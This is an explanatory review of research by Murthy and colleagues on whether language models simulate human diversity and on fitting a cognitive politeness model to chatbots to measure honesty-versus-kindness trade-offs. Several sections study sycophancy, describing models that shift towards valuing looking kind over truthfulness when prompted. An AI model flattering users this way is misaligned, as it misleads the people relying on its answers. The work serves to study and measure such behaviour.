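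In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had people write metaphors, then built personas from those people's backgrounds and ran them on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-27b and GPT-4o mini. Every simulated set of metaphors was less diverse than every human set, even the one by people who had received ideas from an AI. Claude did best, with 75% of the diversity of people working without AI. Raising the temperature helped up to a point, but beyond it about one word in seven from GPT-4o mini was gibberish.

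These personas used much better information than Murthy's randomly assembled ones, so careless prompting can't explain the gap. However, the task was creative, and the measure was how widely the metaphors varied in meaning. That measure doesn't separate differences between individuals from variation within each individual, which Murthy's design was mainly meant to do.

Larger models may not be better at reproducing the variety in people's answers. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) tested models on word associations. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, behaved like one typical person who always gives the most common answer. Two models close in size to those Murthy studied looked more like a group of individuals, though they didn't match human patterns either.

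The study closest to Murthy's color task had inconsistent results. Salim and Mueller (2026), in *When Do LLM Personas Support Visualization Design?*, gave three OpenAI models 43 personality profiles and asked for colors for six concepts, including *banana* and *serenity*. They tested whether profiles that differed more in personality also produced colors that differed more. This held for none of the concepts in GPT-4o-mini, all six in GPT-4.1-mini and two in GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's result isn't strictly comparable, because the model had no temperature setting and they had to vary its answers another way, but there is still no steady improvement from one generation to the next. A link between personality and color also doesn't show that a simulated population is realistic, since Salim and Mueller didn't compare the colors with those chosen by people with the same personalities.

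Other researchers have begun to describe Murthy's finding more broadly than the experiments support. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026), for instance, cites it as evidence that instruction tuning and safety alignment both reduce conceptual and behavioural diversity. Murthy and colleagues mostly used instruction-tuned models as the baseline, so their comparison provides little evidence about the effects of instruction tuning.

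## How does Murthy now use models of human communication to study AI?

Murthy followed the diversity paper, which was about differences between people, with a project on conflicting goals within one speaker. For example, when a friend bakes an awful cake and asks how it tasted, the speaker wants to be both truthful and kind. Chatbot developers have a similar problem because they want answers that are accurate but also agreeable to users. A model that puts too much weight on pleasing the user is sycophantic.

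Murthy and six colleagues presented the work at workshops in 2025, at one under the title *Inside you are many wolves*. The final version, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Besides Ullman and Hu, the team included Peng Qian, from Harvard's psychology department, who had led a 2024 study that modelled how people use loopholes. Rosie Zhao and Sham Kakade, from the Kempner Institute, had studied how reinforcement learning changes language models. Markus Wulfmeier of Google DeepMind had worked on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. The paper tries to do roughly the same with chatbots, because preference training gives them tendencies that nobody can look up directly.

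### A model of politeness

The cognitive model comes from Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*. They assume that a speaker has three goals and assign each possible remark a utility, or score, for each goal:

- Informational utility is higher when the listener is more likely to work out the speaker's real opinion.
- Social utility is higher when the remark implies a better opinion of the cake, which makes the listener feel good.
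- Presentational utility is higher when the listener is more likely to think that the speaker has a particular mix of honesty and kindness.

The weights ω_inf, ω_soc and ω_pre are the shares of the three goals in the speaker's choice. The number φ is the mix of kindness and informativeness that the speaker wants to project, from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative). A speaker with a low φ and a high ω_pre can therefore care a great deal about seeming kind while giving little weight to the listener's feelings.

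Yoon and colleagues build this speaker up in layers, starting with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. A first-order speaker talks to that listener and has only the informational and social goals, so here φ is the actual balance between the two. If the cake deserves a rating of *s*, the probability of choosing remark *u* is:

P(*u* | *s*, φ) ∝ exp(α × [φ × ln P(*s* | *u*) + (1 − φ) × E(*V* | *u*)])

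P(*s* | *u*) is the probability that the literal listener infers the right rating from the remark, and E(*V* | *u*) is the average rating this listener would expect. α controls how reliably the speaker picks the option with the higher score. The symbol ∝ means the results still need dividing by their total to give probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose the cake deserves one star, α is 1 and the speaker can only say "terrible" or "not amazing". With some invented numbers for what the listener would infer, the calculation goes like this:

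| | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of conveying one star | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Natural logarithm of that chance | −0.22 | −1.20 |
| Expected rating in stars | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Score when φ = 0.8 | 0.06 | −0.52 |
| Probability when φ = 0.8 | 64% | 36% |
| Score when φ = 0.3 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Probability when φ = 0.3 | 40% | 60% |

A more sophisticated listener knows that people are sometimes just being nice. Suppose this listener has already tasted the cake, knows it deserves one star, and thinks the speaker's φ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.3. The listener should put the chance that this is the kinder speaker at about 63% after hearing "not amazing" and about 38% after hearing "terrible". In the full model, the listener has to infer φ and the cake's quality at the same time.

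The second-order speaker anticipates those inferences and can choose words partly for the impression they give. Yoon and colleagues used this to explain indirect remarks. In their model, a speaker describing bad work says "terrible" to look honest and "amazing" to look kind, but prefers something like "not amazing" to look both. People also used more indirect language about bad work when they had both goals, and the model with three goals matched their choices better than versions with fewer.

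### Fitting the model to chatbots

Murthy and colleagues gave language models the same kind of scenario, with cakes, poems and presentations that deserved between one and five stars. The models chose from eight remarks: "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing" and the negative of each. In some versions the model predicted what a third person would say, and in others it advised the user or gave its own remark.

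The formula also requires a measure of what each remark literally means to a given model, so the researchers asked the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone who gave the cake one star thought it was "terrible". They then estimated the values of φ, α and the three weights that best explained the model's choices.

The commercial models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini. They were widely used in early 2025, but their developers have since replaced them with much stronger models, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to how chatbots behave now.

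The newer model in each pair could reason before answering, with low or medium effort. Compared with no reasoning, φ was 0.228 higher with low effort and 0.211 higher with medium effort. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is a substantial shift towards the goal of appearing informative.

It isn't clear that reasoning caused the change, though. The models with no reasoning were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, while the results for low and medium effort came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. Any other difference between the older and newer models could have contributed. Low and medium effort were tested on the same models, and φ did not differ significantly between them. Running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched off would be a simple way to check.

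### Instructions to be kind or honest

In other trials, Murthy and colleagues told the models to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. The first instruction sharply raised the models' φ, and the second sharply lowered it. The combined instruction left it closer to the middle.

People shifted much less than the models. In the data from Yoon and colleagues, φ was 0.49 for people trying to be informative, 0.37 for those trying to be kind and 0.36 for those trying to be both. Murthy and Qian see this as a safety concern because a simple prompt can make a model give up one value for another where people would keep more of a balance.

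However, the instructions were quite extreme. The models had to give accurate feedback "rather than make someone feel good", or the reverse, and the question repeated the goal. In the third-person version, the models had to predict what a speaker with that goal would say. A model could answer "amazing" because that speaker would say it, whatever the model's own tendencies are. The result is better evidence that models follow instructions about tone very closely than that their values are unstable.

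The human and model figures also come from slightly different rating scales. Yoon and colleagues used four levels, shown as zero to three hearts, while Murthy and colleagues used five. The meaning of φ depends on the scale because φ weighs rating points against information. In the cake example, counting each star as two points would reduce the chance of "terrible" at φ = 0.8 from 64% to about 60%. The difference in scales is unlikely to explain why the models moved so much further than people, but a small gap between a person's φ and a model's φ wouldn't mean much.

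### The sycophancy prediction

Murthy and colleagues expected sycophancy to appear in the fitted numbers as a low φ, a high presentational weight and low weights on both information and the listener's feelings. In ordinary terms, a sycophant cares more about looking kind than about telling the truth or doing the other person any good.

All three model families moved to this pattern when the researchers told them to make someone feel good. The change was sharpest between no reasoning and low reasoning effort, although that comparison again involves different models. The instruction to be kind raised the models' presentational weight, whereas people's was lower when they were trying to be kind (0.44) than when they were trying to be informative (0.62).

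This is a fairly weak test of the hypothesis. The three weights are shares of a whole, so a high presentational weight leaves less for the other two. Wanting to please is also hard to distinguish from wanting to look kind, since both lead to lavish praise. Yoon and colleagues found that a speaker in their model who wants to project kindness favours very positive remarks even more strongly than one who only wants to make the listener feel good. The fitted difference between the two motives may therefore depend on small differences in how often a model chose phrases like "not bad".

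Sycophancy is mainly a worry when nobody has asked for it. These models were following the prompt, and without such a prompt they mostly leaned towards being informative. Murthy and colleagues suggest trying the method on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic. That would be a much better test, because the right answer would be known in advance.

### Eight ways of training a model

Researchers can learn little from the commercial models about which part of training produced a result, so Murthy and colleagues trained smaller open models for the second half of the study. They used every combination of two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods.

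The starting models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One dataset, UltraFeedback, contains artificially generated preferences that favour following instructions, truthfulness and honesty. The other, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, contains human preferences and places more emphasis on helpfulness and harmlessness. The two training methods were PPO, which uses a second model as a reward model, as in classic RLHF, and DPO, which learns directly from the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

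The researchers fine-tuned each model for one round on the preferred answers before the preference training. They gave each model the politeness test at regular intervals during the preference training and found that the largest changes came in the first quarter. A developer who wants to steer these tendencies may need to check for them early.

The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method. Qwen consistently had a higher informational weight and a lower presentational weight than Llama. UltraFeedback led to more weight on information and HH-RLHF to more on the listener's feelings, as one would expect from their contents. But the datasets only moved each model from where it had started, and the two models did not converge.

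φ was an exception. PPO brought it to about 0.7 for both models and both datasets, while DPO took Qwen almost to 1 and left Llama more balanced. So for the image that a speaker wants to project, the method did make a difference. Murthy and colleagues point out that PPO and DPO may have looked more alike than they really are, because the training was short and the reward model for PPO had itself learned from parts of both datasets.

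Murthy and colleagues suggest that the starting model's influence comes from the base model and its pre-training data. That's plausible, but the "Instruct" in both names means the developers had already trained these models to follow instructions. The difference between Qwen and Llama could have arisen at that stage. Two starting models are also a small sample for a general conclusion.

Another study makes the explanation more likely. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models and found significant differences on several dimensions of human value. They trace these differences to the language models the reward models were built from. If they are right, developers can't rely on better preference data alone to remove a bias, because the reward model may also inherit biases from its language model.

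### From fitted weights to values

A fitted weight summarizes a model's choices. A high informational weight means that the model chose remarks much as a hypothetical speaker with that weight would. It doesn't show that anything inside the model trades off honesty against kindness. Murthy and colleagues often use the more careful phrase "behavioral profiles", but they also write about the models' values and internal trade-offs, which is a stronger claim.

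They checked whether the fitted numbers could predict answers from the commercial models that they had left out of the fitting. The average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for numbers drawn at random. The fit therefore captured something, but random numbers are easy to beat. Yoon and colleagues tested the human data more strictly by comparing the full model with simpler versions, but there is no such comparison for the language models. If two goals explained the choices as well as three, there would be little reason to believe in the presentational weight, which the sycophancy result depends on.

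The held-back answers also came from the same task. A harder test would use the weights from the cake scenarios to predict other behaviour, such as whether a model corrects a user's mistake or how frankly it criticises a business plan. φ would be more convincing if it could predict new choices, as the impatience parameter *k* can.

Murthy and colleagues caution that researchers usually design cognitive models for one narrow task, so the models don't transfer easily to open-ended conversation. They add that a model as complex as the second-order speaker may be hard to estimate reliably, and that the three goals come from studies of people and may not best describe a language model.

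The team also tried to move beyond multiple choice, with limited success. Smaller models had trouble writing remarks that covered the whole range from one star to five, and using the models' own probabilities for those remarks caused further difficulties. In 2025, Haoran Zhao and Hawkins, Murthy's co-author from Princeton, used the same politeness model to compare the strategies of people and language models when they write freely.

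The training experiments are probably the best reason to take the numbers seriously. The researchers expected data that rewards truthfulness to increase the weight on information, and it did for both starting models. This supports using the method to compare versions of a model, even if nobody yet knows what the weights correspond to inside it.

### Current aims and other projects

Murthy's stated aim is to help make AI models safe, flexible and cooperative social partners that serve varied forms of human intelligence. Brown University scheduled a talk by Murthy for 20 February 2026 on conceptual diversity and value trade-offs in alignment. No later first-author paper seems to have appeared.

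Murthy and Qian want to apply other cognitive models to behaviour that matters for safety, perhaps starting with Qian's model of loopholes, and to connect these models with what happens inside an AI system. They also hope to find training methods that give developers more control over trade-offs. Language models might also help researchers study how human social intelligence evolved, by showing which trade-offs emerge from learning and which need deliberate shaping.

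Murthy has already worked on the internals of language models as part of a large team led by Can Rager and Ekdeep Singh Lubana, who had also commented on the politeness project. Their 2025 preprint, *Priors in Time*, examines sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate features people can interpret. It shows that the standard versions treat each position in a text as independent of the others, although up to 80% of the variation in a model's activity at one position was predictable from the previous 500 tokens (words or parts of words). The team's alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits this activity into a part that is predictable from context and a part that is new. It did better than existing autoencoders at finding where events in a story begin and end, and at handling sentences whose structure misleads the reader at first. Murthy is seventh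 of the preprint's 16 authors, so it is weaker evidence of Murthy's own direction than the politeness paper.

Through MATS, an AI safety research training programme, Murthy has also worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on combining human and AI judgement to oversee AI agents. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the reasons human judgement alone may be inadequate.

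Combining human and AI judgements has turned out to be difficult. In a separate study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related tasks. People and AI systems made different enough mistakes that a combination could in principle beat either alone. But when people had help from an AI, they corrected fewer of its errors, even when their overall accuracy improved. On average, methods for merging the two sets of judgements improved little on the better source alone.
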